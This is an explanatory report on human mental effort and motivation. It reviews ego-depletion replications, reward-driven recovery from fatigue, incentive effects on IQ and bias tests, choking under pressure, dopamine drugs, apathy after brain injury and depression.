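An older theory, which Roy Baumeister and colleagues proposed in 1998, is that self-control draws on a limited resource, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. They called this *ego depletion*. In a typical experiment, some participants start with a task that demands self-control and others start with an easier one. Everyone then does a second task that demands self-control, and the theory predicts that the first group will do worse on it.

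An early analysis of many such experiments found a medium-sized effect, but later analyses found signs of bias in the research. Groups of laboratories then jointly repeated the experiments, using methods they had registered in advance. The two largest projects are *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues, 2016) and *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs and colleagues, 2021). *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (Dang, Barker and colleagues, 2020) used the Stroop task to tire people and an eye-movement task to measure the result. The effect size d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations.

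| Replication | Laboratories | Participants | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagger and colleagues | 23 | 2,141 | 0.04 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.15) |
| Dang and colleagues | 12 | 1,775 | 0.10, significant |
| Vohs and colleagues | 36 | 3,531 | 0.06, not significant |

If scores on the second task had a standard deviation of 15 points, these effects would be between 0.6 and 1.5 points. The estimates depend on which participants are included. Dang and colleagues' effect rose to 0.16 when they left out people who might have answered at random. In Vohs and colleagues' main analysis, the data were four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was an effect of about 0.30, but they found a significant effect of 0.08 when they included everyone they had planned to exclude.

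There may therefore be a small effect, but it is much weaker than the early research suggested. Defenders of the theory can object that the first tasks were too mild. Discover's *The end of ego depletion theory* reports that the 2016 team used a newer computer task because it considered the original ones too elaborate for so many laboratories. Vohs and colleagues also found a larger effect among people who reported more fatigue, though only in an exploratory analysis. These replications can't rule out an effect that takes hours to build up, such as the chemical changes that Wiehler and colleagues looked for after a day of hard tasks.

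### Recovery when the pay or the task changes

Hopstaken, van der Linden and colleagues (2015), in *A multifaceted investigation of the link between mental fatigue and task disengagement*, had people do the N-back for two hours. Their performance fell, and so did their pupil size and P3, an electrical response in the brain to events that matter for a task. All three rose again when the researchers raised the rewards. If the work had used up people's ability to concentrate, the offer of more money should not have restored it within minutes. In *The window of my eyes* (2015), the same group found that sufficient rewards also restored the widening of tired people's pupils in response to what they saw.

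Other researchers changed the pay repeatedly. In *The Role of Motivation as a Factor in Mental Fatigue* (2019), 20 people did a memory task for two and a half hours, in 14 blocks that alternated between paid and unpaid. Their performance declined only in the unpaid blocks. A follow-up, *The effects of intrinsic motivation on mental fatigue*, tried to motivate people without money and found broadly similar results. In *Physiological Predictors of Operator Performance*, people reported more fatigue and effort the longer they worked, but less when the researchers added a reward.

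*Detours increase local knowledge* also offers some evidence of where the attention goes. In its experiment, people who had repeatedly exerted self-control did worse than a control group at comparing numbers, but better at recognising the distractors that had appeared during the task. They could evidently still take things in, and had taken in more of what they were supposed to ignore.

Changing tasks can help too, but this is weaker evidence that people are reallocating effort. Agrawal and colleagues describe experiments by Helton and Russell in which people had to stay alert for a signal. People who rested partway through did better afterwards than those who carried on. Those who switched to a different task fell in between, and they benefited more when the new task was less similar to the original. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that a similar task leaves less opportunity for replay. But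 the result would also make sense if each kind of work used up its own resource, since a similar task would keep using the same one.

### Declines that extra pay doesn't reverse

Gergelyfi, Jacob and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociation between mental fatigue and motivational state during prolonged mental activity*, found a flaw in experiments that raise the pay only at the end. Suppose a person would get 80% right for low pay and 90% for high pay when rested, but 70% and 80% after two hours. A researcher who starts with low pay and switches to high pay at the end sees her score fall from 80% to 70% and return to 80%, and concludes that she has fully recovered. But her score at high pay has dropped ten points, which the researcher missed by not testing her at high pay when she was rested.

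Gergelyfi and colleagues varied the pay throughout their experiment. Eighteen regular Sudoku players solved puzzles for two hours in half-hour sessions, and took a memory test before the first session and after each one. In the test, they saw all but one of the numbers from 1 to 8 or from 1 to 9 in random order and had to name the missing one. A right answer earned 1, 10 or 50 points, which the researchers later converted into money.

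People were more accurate when more points were at stake. Their accuracy rose at first, probably through practice, and then gradually fell. The fall was not significantly smaller at 50 points than at 1 point (p = 0.25), though it should have been if people had simply stopped thinking the test was worth the effort. Their pupil responses to the rewards didn't fade. In a simple test of reaction time, where pay also made a difference, people became faster as the session went on. They enjoyed the tasks less by the end but reported trying just as hard.

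Gergelyfi and colleagues concluded that mental fatigue does not require a loss of motivation. But their experiment was small and accuracy declined only slightly, so a modest benefit of high pay would be hard to detect. They also had no comparison group that spent the time on something less tiring. Still, the results give some reason to think that long work can reduce people's capacity as well as how much of it they use. Both could happen at once, since a tired person might have less capacity than before and still use only part of it until someone raises the pay.

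Some fatigue also outlasts the task. In *Persistence of Mental Fatigue on Motor Control*, people who did 32 minutes of demanding work still felt more tired 20 minutes after finishing than they had at the start. An opportunity cost should end with the task, although Agrawal and colleagues could say that the person still has something to go over. In *The Effects of Time on Task in Response Selection*, breaks returned ratings of fatigue almost to their starting level, but ratings of motivation followed a different pattern. This is hard to explain if fatigue is only a loss of motivation.

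Agrawal and colleagues discuss a result that fits their model badly. In an experiment by Milyavskaya and colleagues, a boring task made people feel more tired than a demanding one. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the rating scale may have been misleading, or that bored people's minds wandered and this tired them. They also expect people with damage to the hippocampus to get tired, even though the model's best-studied form of replay depends on that region. They suggest that other regions may do similar work, or may register the need for replay when the hippocampus can't provide it. In 2021, they wrote that nobody had directly tested whether fatigue reflects the value of replay. They proposed disrupting this kind of processing with magnetic stimulation and measuring whether people then felt less inclined to rest.

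### What makes a task boring

Although rest may be valuable, people typically did not enjoy doing nothing in the 11 studies in *Just think* (Wilson, Reinhard and colleagues, 2014). Left alone in a room for 6 to 15 minutes with only their thoughts, participants much preferred mundane activities. Many chose to give themselves electric shocks, about a quarter of the women and two-thirds of the men according to The Washington Post's *Most men would rather shock themselves than be alone with their thoughts*.

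In Agrawal and colleagues' model, rest is valuable when a person has something useful to go over, but these participants had not been struggling with a hard task beforehand. The room also offered nothing to discover. *Boredom and curiosity*, a review, compares boredom to hunger, which almost any food will satisfy, and curiosity to an appetite for something in particular. Even a shock gives a bored person some stimulation. But the findings may apply less broadly to thinking than the study's title suggests. Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014) questioned the study's interpretation in *Is thinking really aversive?*, and a writer for The Psychologist wondered whether the shock result would hold for people who weren't students.

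Two of the researchers, Westgate and Wilson, later proposed a more general account in *Boring thoughts and bored minds* (2018). They argue that people get bored when a task demands too much or too little of their attention, or when it serves no goal they value. A distraction can therefore make an interesting task boring, and in one experiment people who did a comprehension task with background noise reported more boredom. A better purpose can make a task less boring, as Westgate and Wilson found when good performance earned money for charity.

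Experiments by Geana and colleagues, which Agrawal and colleagues also describe, varied what people could learn and what else they could do. Participants guessed the next number in a series. In one version, the numbers clustered around an average that people could learn. In another, the numbers were completely random, and in a third, the researchers gave the answer in advance. People were more bored when they learned less. When they could switch freely between versions, they spent the most time on the one they could learn from, although they would have earned more by staying with the one that gave them the answers.

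In a further experiment, people played a game of choosing between two options and knew what they would be doing next. Those with a more interesting task to come found the game more boring, and the more bored people were, the more they explored within it. Nobody could leave the game early, so people seem to compare their present task even with things they could not be doing at the time.

### Goals that start out equal

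Two goals that are worth the same at first can differ in value later. Suppose a clerk values an hour of checking invoices at 10, all of it for the pay. She also values an hour with a new accounting program at 10, but 6 of that is for the pay and 4 is for what she will learn. Her best alternative is worth 8, so at first she would work at either task. Once she has mastered the program, an hour with it is worth only 6, and her mind will start to wander to other things. She will keep checking the invoices until something worth more than 10 comes along.

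A person therefore keeps thinking about an adopted goal only while it competes well with everything else they could think about. This is hard to reconcile with equal deployment, as are the experiments in which people kept up their performance only when they were paid. It is consistent with value-scaled deployment if value means what a goal is worth now, compared with the alternatives. A researcher who measured value only at the start could mistake a later change in it for an effect of the goal's content.

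The anagram test has this problem. The volunteer values her own pay and the donation to the animal shelter equally at the start, and she might do equally well for both in the first ten minutes. An hour later, she might do better for the shelter because its purpose makes the anagrams less dull. The researcher could then ask her to choose between the two payments again. If she now prefers the donation, she no longer values the goals equally, which could explain the gap. If she is still indifferent but keeps doing better for the shelter, the goal's content may be affecting her performance in some other way.

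## Incentive experiments on unused ability

The anagram test compares two goals of equal value. Many more experiments keep the goal and task the same but raise the value of success. Suppose a clerk finds 70% of the errors in a stack of invoices on Monday and 90% in an equally hard stack on Tuesday, when her employer offers a bonus for each error she finds. The formal model predicts this kind of improvement if people hold back ability on goals they value little.

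### What people could do and what they do

The clerk's score of 90% supports the claim, at least for invoices, that a person would pursue any goal well if she had enough reason to. The gap between 70% and 90% counts against another claim, easily confused with the first, that she pursues any goal equally well however much reason she has to.

Evidence that human reasoning could work equally well for any goal has to come from people at their best, on as wide a range of goals as possible. Wentworth's example is Benito, who coped with many unfamiliar jobs. But Benito presumably wanted all of them to go well, so the example can't show how cleverly he would plan something he didn't care about. To test whether reasoning ordinarily does work equally well, researchers have to compare people's usual performance with their best, for example by raising the stakes.

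Psychologists make a similar distinction between typical performance, how well someone usually does, and maximal performance, how well she does when she tries as hard as she can. A typist is probably near her maximum speed in a job interview, but not on an ordinary afternoon. Intelligence tests are supposed to measure maximal performance, but people who take one for a research project usually gain nothing from a high score. Gignac, Bartulovich and Salleo (2019), in *Maximum effort may not be required for valid intelligence test score interpretations*, pointed out that nobody had tested how motivated first-year psychology students are when they take such tests, although researchers often rely on these students. As the title suggests, they may not need to try their hardest for their scores to be valid. If the last bit of effort adds little to a score, a person who tries fairly hard will get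 nearly the same result as one who tries as hard as she can.

### Paying people to take intelligence tests

*Role of test motivation in intelligence testing* (Duckworth, Quinn and colleagues, 2011) was for over a decade the main evidence that many people hold back on these tests. It combined experiments in which 2,008 people, in 46 samples, took a test with or without a reward. On average, rewards raised scores by 0.64 standard deviations, or 9.6 points on the usual IQ scale. According to Penn Today's *What role does motivation play in IQ testing?* (2011), the gain was about four points for people who started above average and almost fifteen for those who started below. If so, many low scores would partly reflect a lack of interest in the test.

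Duckworth and her co-authors retracted the paper in May 2025. As Retraction Watch's *IQ study retracted in fallout from decades-old misconduct report* (2025) explains, their data included a 1978 study by the psychologist Stephen Breuning, which reported that record albums, portable radios and other rewards raised IQ scores. In 1987, a US government report found that Breuning had fabricated results in other work, and the journal that published the 1978 study retracted it in December 2024. When the team left the study out, the average effect shrank but was still statistically significant. However, all four of their statistical tests now gave strong evidence of publication bias, which arises when studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than studies that don't. After they corrected for this bias, the estimate fell to 0.16, or about 2.4 IQ points, and was no longer significant.

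The paper's other half did not depend on Breuning's data. Observers watched videos of adolescent boys taking an IQ test and rated how motivated they seemed. Boys with higher ratings tended to score higher. But a boy may look more motivated because he finds the questions easy.

Experiments with adults have found small effects or none. Gignac (2018), in *A moderate financial incentive can increase effort*, gave 99 volunteers a set of intelligence tests with and without payment. They reported trying harder when he paid them, but their scores did not improve significantly. Gignac also noted that only two of the 46 samples in the 2011 analysis were of adults. Timothy Bates and Gignac (2022) then ran three randomised experiments, none of which found a significant effect. Their combined estimate was 0.17, very close to the corrected figure from the 2011 data, and there was no sign that larger payments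 had a larger effect.

*Is trying harder enough?* (2025) estimated the effect of effort itself, since a payment can fail to raise scores because it doesn't make people try harder. In one experiment, 500 adults took a three-minute test of picturing how folded paper would look. The researchers then offered half of them £2 for getting at least one more item right on a second version. Before the second test, everyone said how hard they intended to try. The offer raised their stated effort, but the estimated effect of effort on scores was close to zero (0.04, p = 0.89). A second experiment with 1,237 people gave a larger estimate of 0.27, which was not significant either.

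The researchers concluded that effort does not raise scores on ability tests, and even proposed this as a "central dogma of cognition". Their data don't support such a strong claim. Their method amounts to dividing the payment's effect on scores by its effect on stated effort, so the estimate is imprecise when the payment changes effort only a little. For example, if a payment raises effort by 0.2 standard deviations and scores by 0.05, the estimate is 0.25, but if chance adds another 0.05 to the scores, the estimate doubles. In the larger experiment, the 95% interval ran from −0.07 to 0.62, so a sizeable effect remains possible. People who sign up for paid tests may also be trying fairly hard already, which would leave them little unused ability to show.

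A better argument in the paper is about when people rate their effort. Among 393 people who took a sentence-checking test, effort ratings made after the test correlated with scores (0.24), but ratings made before it did not (0.03). People seem to judge how hard they tried partly by how well they did. Timing isn't the whole explanation, though, because a different questionnaire in the largest experiment correlated 0.36 with scores even though people filled it in before the test. By then they had taken the first version of the test and may have had some idea of how good they were.

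School students sometimes respond more. Gneezy, List and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Success in Education*, offered students in two American and four Shanghai high schools money to do well on a test. The American students improved substantially, but the Shanghai students, who do very well on such tests, did not. According to The Hechinger Report, the researchers estimated that the United States might have come 19th instead of 36th in an international mathematics ranking if its students had received $25. The Shanghai students, paid or unpaid, still got almost twice as many answers right as the paid Americans.

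The American students evidently had ability that they weren't using. The Shanghai result may mean that the students there valued a good score enough to try their hardest without pay, or that the money meant little to them. In either case, a low-stakes test comes closer to measuring maximal performance in some people than in others, and a ranking by score partly reflects how much each person cares.

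### A month's income for the right answer

A bonus of £2 or $25 might be too small to show what people can do, so Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested a much larger one with 1,236 students in Nairobi. Each student first answered two questions for no bonus. The researchers then offered either 130 or 13,000 Kenyan shillings for a correct answer to a second pair of questions, one of which was chosen at random for payment. The larger sum was more than the median student's monthly income.

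People often get these questions wrong. In one, the task is to find the price of a ball if a bat and ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The right answer is 5, but many people answer 10, which would make the bat cost 110 and the total 120.

Another question concerns breast cancer screening. One per cent of women have the disease, 80% of those who have it test positive, and so do 9.6% of those who don't. How likely is a woman with a positive result to have cancer? Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, while about 95 of the other 990 also test positive. The answer is therefore

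8 / (8 + 95) ≈ 7.8%

Most people answer with a much higher figure because they give too little weight to how rare the disease is. The researchers asked some such questions in percentages and others in whole numbers with a diagram.

In a third task, students saw four cards marked 3, 8, green and brown, and had to choose which to turn over to test the rule that every card with an even number on one side is green on the other. The correct choices are the 8 and the brown card, because only these could break the rule. In an easier version with the same logic, people choose which customers in a bar to check for under-age drinking. The last task tested whether an arbitrary number influenced students' estimates of unrelated quantities.

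| Task | Seconds per question, small bonus | Seconds, very large bonus | Correct, small bonus | Change with very large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball, and a similar puzzle | 157 | 213 | 38% | +9.9 points |
| Rare events, in percentages | 303 | 445 | 11% | −2.7 |
| Rare events, in whole numbers | 369 | 560 | 25% | +7.5 |
| Testing a rule, numbered cards | 175 | 227 | 19% | −4.8 |
| Testing a rule, drinkers in a bar | 106 | 135 | 59% | +2.8 |
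| Estimates after an arbitrary number | 98 | 121 | Not measured this way | No significant change in bias |

The very large bonus made students spend about 40% more time, but only the improvement on the bat-and-ball puzzles was statistically significant. The experiment ruled out gains of more than 3 or 4 points on the two most abstract tasks, but a gain of 14 to 18 points remains possible on the easier versions. Enke and colleagues had asked 68 economists and students to predict the results. These forecasters expected performance to improve by about a quarter when the bonus rose from small to very large.

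Time is only a rough measure of effort, since a nervous student might spend the extra minutes rereading the question. But the students responded to the money, so indifference alone can't explain their persistent errors. In terms of the earlier formula, deployment rose and performance stayed nearly the same, which suggests that capacity was the limit. Among students with the same bonus, an extra minute was associated with only about one more percentage point of accuracy. A student who doesn't know how to combine the rarity of a disease with the accuracy of a test can apply the wrong method more carefully and still get the wrong answer.

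The bat-and-ball puzzle is different because anyone who checks the intuitive answer can see that it is wrong. Enke and colleagues suggest that people need effort to overcome a gut feeling, but that on the harder problems they need "the right way of looking at the problem". The wording of the questions mattered more than the size of the bonus. Students offered the small bonus were three times as likely to test the rule correctly when the question was about a bar as when it was about numbered cards, while a bonus a hundred times as large did not significantly change performance on either version. Nisbett and colleagues also found that a short course on sampling improved people's statistical reasoning. Teaching can give people a method they don't yet have, which a reward cannot bring out.

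Overconfidence is another possible explanation. Students were fairly sure of their answers, and the larger bonus hardly changed their confidence. Someone who believes she has solved a problem has no reason to look for another approach, even for a month's income. She may be able to find the right method but never look for it. If so, telling students that their first answer was wrong should help many of them, but it would help less if they lacked the method.

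These results count against the idea that a sufficiently motivated person could immediately reason well about anything. They are weaker evidence against a general ability to pursue goals over weeks or months, because the students worked alone for about an hour. With more time, some might have read a statistics textbook or asked a friend. A planner like the one Wentworth describes would treat the missing knowledge as a subproblem to solve first.

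### When higher stakes make people worse

People sometimes perform worse when more depends on the result, although value-scaled deployment might seem to rule this out. Psychologists call this choking under pressure. Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues tested it with 87 people in rural India in *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes* (working paper 2005, journal version 2009). Participants played six games that required memory, creativity or a steady hand, such as repeating a sequence of lights or fitting nine metal pieces into a frame. They could earn up to 4, 40 or 400 rupees on each game. Average spending per person in rural India was about 495 rupees a month.

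Participants reached the top level of performance in 26% and 22% of games when playing for the two smaller sums, but in only 6% when playing for the largest. None of those playing for 400 rupees fitted the nine pieces together fast enough for the full reward, compared with a quarter of those playing for 4. Results varied from game to game, however, and the stakes made no clear difference in one that involved throwing balls at a target.

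A second experiment compared thinking with simple exertion. Twenty-four MIT students looked for pairs of numbers that added up to 10, and also pressed two keys in turn as fast as they could, for a maximum of either $30 or $300. With higher stakes, they earned a larger share of the available money for pressing keys but a smaller share for finding pairs. The students evidently wanted the money, since they worked harder for it when only speed mattered.

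Ariely and colleagues suggest several reasons for choking. A person may start to think consciously about movements she normally makes automatically. She may concentrate so narrowly that she misses an unusual solution, or she may keep thinking about the money. In Shenhav and colleagues' terms, the stakes could raise the intensity of control while directing some of it at the wrong process. If so, we couldn't safely infer from a poor score that someone didn't care.

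In their third experiment, 39 students in Chicago solved anagrams for 33 cents each, sometimes alone and sometimes in front of the group. In one minute, they solved an average of 1.16 out of three when alone and 0.67 when the others were watching. The researchers treat the audience as a source of motivation, but it may also have been a distraction, so this experiment is weaker evidence about motivation than the experiments with money.

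Enke and colleagues' later experiment also had stakes high enough that people might choke, since one answer could be worth a month's income, but they found no significant fall in performance on any task. Their students had plenty of time, whereas most of the games in India had a time limit or a fixed number of attempts. That might explain the different results, though the two groups also differed in education and did different kinds of task. High stakes may therefore cause choking, but they don't do so reliably.

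More independent tests would also be useful because, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* (2026), a journal retracted another of Ariely's papers in September 2026 after researchers questioned its data. The retraction does not concern the experiments on stakes.

### The cost of adjusting effort

People may also fail to respond to a reward because adjusting their effort is itself demanding. Kukkonen, Braem and colleagues (2025), in *The Cost of Regulating Effort*, tested this in four online experiments with 45 to 50 people each. Participants did the Stroop task in two experiments and judged which way a cloud of dots was moving in the other two. A symbol showed them whether a correct answer would earn 1p or 5p and whether the task would be easy or hard. The symbol applied only to the next item in one version of each task and to the next six items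 in the other.

Participants had to pass a quiz on what the symbols meant before they started, yet higher pay improved performance only when the symbol applied to six items. In that condition, people responded roughly 1% faster (about four milliseconds) for 5p than for 1p in the Stroop task. In the dots task, they were more accurate for the higher pay, but only on easy items.

A fixed cost of adjustment could produce this pattern. Suppose trying harder is worth an extra 1p per item to a participant, after subtracting the effort it takes, and each change in her level of effort costs her the equivalent of 3p. She loses 2p if she adjusts for one item and gains 3p if she adjusts for six. When the pay changes with every item, she does best to choose one level of effort and ignore the symbols.

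The benefit of higher pay didn't grow over the six items, so people were probably not just slow to adjust. Kukkonen and colleagues think participants decided whether the information was worth using. They cite similar results from Ivan Grahek and colleagues, who found that reward made more difference when it stayed the same for a whole block than when it changed every few items. Grahek's group extended the theory of the expected value of control to include the difficulty of adjusting to such changes.

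But the effects were small, and different people took part in the short and long versions. The long version also showed the symbol for four seconds instead of one, which may have given people more time to act on it. In other experiments, rewards improved performance even when they changed with every item. Kukkonen and colleagues suggest that their symbols may have been harder to use because they indicated both pay and difficulty.

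If adjusting effort is hard, a person can seem to treat two goals equally even when she values one more. A clerk who switches every minute between an important client's invoices and a trivial form might work at the same steady pace on both. Given a morning for each, she might take much more care with the client's invoices. The anagram test could have the same problem if its rounds were very short and switched at random between the volunteer's own pay and the donation. She might then score equally on both only because she had stopped adjusting her effort. The researcher could avoid this by using longer blocks and randomising their order.

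### Changing the price but not the purpose

Better performance with a bonus supports value-scaled deployment over equal deployment, but it doesn't show whether a goal's content matters. The American students had the same mathematics to do with or without payment, and the researchers changed only how much a good score was worth. Experiments that pay people for accurate answers to political questions have the same limitation, unless they also compare different political conclusions.

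Money can also change what a person takes the goal to be. Ariely and colleagues describe a study in which students collected donations door to door. Those who received a small commission visited fewer houses and raised less than those who received nothing. Although the commission should have made success more valuable, it may have led students to see collecting as a badly paid job rather than a good deed. *Experimental methods*, a paper on payments in economics experiments, also warns that small incentives can weaken the interest people already have in a task.

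A better test would vary the stakes for two purposes and compare the scores at each level. Suppose the anagram volunteer, who is indifferent between £20 for herself and £35 for the animal shelter, is also indifferent between £40 for herself and £80 for the shelter. If value is all that matters, her scores for the two purposes should match at both levels. For example, she might solve 60% of the anagrams at the lower stakes and 70% at the higher ones, whoever gets the money. If she instead solved 66% and 76% when working for the shelter, a difference in how much she valued the rewards would be a poor explanation, since she was indifferent between them at both levels.

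## Drugs, brain injury and depression

A bonus changes what success is worth to a person. Some drugs, injuries and illnesses seem to change how people respond to the same bonus. If one of these made people take on less mental work while leaving their abilities intact, the capacity for mental work and the use of that capacity would have to depend at least partly on different brain processes. It is hard to find a drug, injury or illness that affects only the capacity or only its use.

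### Dopamine and willingness to work

Dopamine is a chemical messenger that helps control movement, learning and the pursuit of rewards. People with Parkinson's disease lose many of the cells that produce it. *Catecholaminergic modulation of the cost of cognitive control in healthy older adults* recounts that patients off their medication gave up rewards to avoid squeezing a handgrip. When they took medication that restores dopamine, they chose the harder squeeze for the larger reward as often as healthy people did. The evidence on mental effort is less clear, although *Neurochemical drivers of effort*, a review, describes a study in which the medication also made patients less likely to avoid demanding mental tasks.

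In *Dopamine Promotes Cognitive Effort by Biasing the Benefits Versus Costs*, Westbrook, van den Bosch and colleagues (2020) studied 50 healthy adults using effort discounting with the N-back. Participants made their choices on three days, after taking methylphenidate (the drug in Ritalin), sulpiride or a placebo. Methylphenidate slows the removal of dopamine and a related chemical, noradrenaline. Sulpiride blocks some dopamine receptors, but the researchers expected their dose to increase dopamine release, because some of those receptors limit how much dopamine cells release. On another day, the researchers used a brain scan to estimate how quickly each person produced dopamine in the striatum, a region deep in the brain.

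People who produced more dopamine were more willing to do the harder levels. Both drugs made the harder levels more attractive, but only to the half of the group who produced less dopamine (p = 0.03 for each drug). The researchers also tracked where people looked while they decided. In Westbrook and colleagues' model of these decisions, methylphenidate gave the benefits of the work more weight.

Participants in the study by Westbrook and colleagues did the N-back before taking the capsules and made their choices afterwards, so the drugs could not have changed their choices by improving their performance that day. This separates willingness from performance, but the study does not show whether the drugs changed performance, because it has no N-back scores from participants on the drugs. A participant who felt sharper on methylphenidate might still have expected to do better next time and chosen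 a harder level for that reason.

Another 50 volunteers in the same project took part in a related experiment, *Methylphenidate boosts choices of mental labor over leisure* (Hofmans, Papadopetraki and colleagues, 2020). They chose between repeating a colour-memory test for €2 and having free time for €0.10 to €2.20. Nobody had to repeat the test, and nobody received the money. The researchers considered two opposite predictions. If dopamine signals opportunity cost, methylphenidate should make free time more tempting, but if dopamine gives benefits more weight relative to costs, the drug should make people choose the test more often. People chose the test 38% of the time on the placebo and significantly more often on methylphenidate (p = 0.007), which favours the second prediction.

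This time, however, the drug had the largest effect on people who produced *more* dopamine, and sulpiride had no significant effect. Hofmans and colleagues suggest that each experiment could detect a change only in people who had room to change. People with high dopamine production already tended to choose the harder level of the N-back over an easier one, but they tended to prefer free time to the task. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results. The experiments provide evidence that methylphenidate can make people more willing to do mental work, but they differ in which people it affected most.

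Other studies suggest that dopamine drugs also affect how well people think. Hofmans and colleagues cite several in which stimulants improved healthy people's memory or control. A later study of 100 people by Westbrook, van den Bosch and colleagues, *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning*, examined learning as well as willingness. It concluded that dopamine can improve both kinds of learning named in its title. In *Dopamine D2-receptor blockade in humans disrupts the effect of effort on learning*, Jarvis, Obawede and colleagues (2026) gave 42 adults either a placebo or a high dose of sulpiride to block dopamine's effects. The sulpiride group was less accurate at learning which of two options was better.

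A clerk who finds more errors in her invoices after taking methylphenidate may be more willing to look for them, better at keeping figures in mind, or both. The drug might also make her do worse. Westbrook told MDedge that he and his colleagues had hypothesised that extra dopamine signalling can cause "a kind of cognitive impulsivity", which leads to mistakes.

### Patients who act when prompted

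The gap between ability and use is wider in some patients with brain damage. *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984) describes three people who had almost stopped doing or thinking anything on their own initiative after poisoning damaged their brains. They had normal intellectual capacities and few or no problems with movement, and when someone stimulated them, their inertia went away. Scans showed damage on both sides of the brain in the basal ganglia, a group of structures that includes the striatum.

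The condition is now known as *auto-activation deficit*. Laplane and Dubois (2001) added in *Auto-Activation Deficit* that patients typically say their minds are empty when nobody is stimulating them. In this report's terms, such a person has nearly normal capacity but deploys almost none of it until someone asks her to. She resembles a mind without a goal, whose abilities work once someone else supplies one.

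A later case shows that this description can be very incomplete. In *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019) describe LD, a 26-year-old kitchen aide they followed for three years after a heroin overdose stopped his circulation and left him in a coma for 15 days. When he woke, he didn't speak or start any activity unless someone prompted him. He said his mind was completely empty. His voice was very quiet, but he could raise it for a while when asked.

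| Test | Typical score | LD at 15 months | LD at 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual reasoning puzzles (Raven's matrices) | 100 ± 15 | 99 | 92 |
| Verbal intelligence | 100 ± 15 | 79 | 84 |
| Longest series of digits repeated | 6 ± 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Words recalled after a delay, without hints | 14 ± 1.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Words recalled after a delay, including those that needed hints | 15 ± 1 | 14 | 14 |
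| Words produced for a given letter | 16 ± 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Categories completed in a card-sorting test | 5 ± 1 | 2 | 3 |

LD's reasoning on the puzzles was close to average, which fits the idea that his ability was intact but idle. The memory test seems to fit it too, since he recalled only five words unaided but 14 with hints, so he had stored many words that he did not retrieve at first. But a hint can narrow the search as well as encourage someone to try, if it names a category such as fruit. The low scores for card sorting and verbal intelligence suggest that LD had lost some abilities as well as the drive to use them.

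LD's recovery helps to separate motivation from thinking. Between 15 and 36 months, his ratings for loss of drive and emotional indifference improved by about 75%. He chose films to watch, went shopping regularly and said that he was dreaming again. If a lack of drive had caused his poor test results, those results should have improved too. He produced more words, but most of his other scores barely changed. Riveros and colleagues conclude that partly separate brain circuits serve motivation and thinking. The damage was worse in the upper part of LD's striatum, which they associate with thinking, than in the lower part, which they associate with motivation.

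A formal test may be a poor measure of drive, though, because the examiner prompts the patient throughout. LD's scores might have stayed the same for that reason, even if he was now using his abilities far more at home. Although he had more drive, he still depended on other people to plan and carry out complex activities. If someone told him to cook dinner, he would have a goal, but he might also need someone to tell him when to put the rice on.

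An experiment could try to separate help with motivation from help with planning. In one condition, a companion would offer a patient a reward for making dinner, without instructions. In another, he would provide a list of steps but no reward. If the reward were enough, the patient would seem to have lacked mainly motivation. If only the list helped, the prompts that seem to restore a patient's drive may work partly because they provide part of the plan.

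LD's case is hard to generalise from. He had reduced blood flow in the front of the brain and some shrinkage of the hippocampus, and his slurred, hurried speech may have lowered his scores on timed spoken tests. Levodopa, a drug that the body turns into dopamine, made no noticeable difference to him. Riveros and colleagues also describe patients with more selective problems. One had lost initiative but could still plan and switch between tasks, while another had trouble with planning and similar skills but had not lost initiative. Together, these patients are better evidence for separate processes than LD alone, because a general loss of brain function would not easily produce both patterns. But there are very few such cases, and many injuries affect several functions at once. *Disrupted Auto-Activation, Dysexecutive and Confabulating Syndrome* (De Witte, Engelborghs and colleagues, 2008),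 for example, describes a stroke patient who had lost initiative, had poor control over thought and also produced false memories.

It is also unclear whether patients who do nothing have stopped wanting things or still want them but cannot act. *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy* reports that people with a form of dementia explored little even in a room with their favourite food, drinks, magazines and music, which could fit either explanation. If patients still want things but cannot act, raising the reward might achieve nothing, contrary to what value-scaled deployment predicts.

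### One low score, several causes of depression's effects

People with depression often do badly on tests of memory and attention. They may have lost some ability, but they may also expect less pleasure from success, find effort more costly or believe that trying won't help. Stolicyn, Romaniuk and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Link Between Motivational Factors and Cognitive Deficits in Depression*, adapted the expected value of control to distinguish these possibilities. In their model, the value of using an amount of effort f is

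U(f) = V₊ × P(f, α) + V₋ × [1 − P(f, α)] − η × f

V₊ is the value of a right answer, V₋ is the (negative) value of a mistake and η is the value lost per unit of effort. P is the probability of success that the person expects, and α is how strongly she believes that her effort affects the result. She chooses the level of effort, f, with the highest value. Her effort remains as effective as before, whatever she believes, so a low α harms her performance only by making her try less.

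The researchers applied the model to a task in which people see a pattern and have to pick it out of four similar ones a few seconds later. Memorising more of the pattern's features takes more effort but improves the chance of being right. After a mistake, the simulated person decides that the task is harder than she thought and memorises more next time.

| Simulated person | Correct | Improvement after a mistake | Brain response to feedback |
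|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 89.8% | 4.7 points | 1.80 |
| Values a right answer 79% less | 79.2% | 1.7 points | 0.97 |
| Believes 40% less in her own control | 79.1% | 1.4 points | 1.15 |

The two simulated patients' answers are almost indistinguishable. The cut in value had to be much bigger than the cut in belief, presumably because someone who no longer enjoys being right may still want to avoid being wrong. Increasing how bad mistakes felt did not lower accuracy on this task.

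The volunteer who judges sums could also reach the same score for several reasons, and raising her pay would not reveal which one applied. If she believes that effort brings only a fraction α of the improvement it really brings, her accuracy at a cost of b and a reward of R is

1 − b/(αR)

When R is 10 and α and b are both 1, she gets 90% right. If R falls to 5, α falls to 0.5 or b rises to 2, she gets 80% right. Doubling R then brings her back to 90% in all three cases. A researcher who saw this recovery could conclude that she still had the ability, but could not tell why she had stopped using it.

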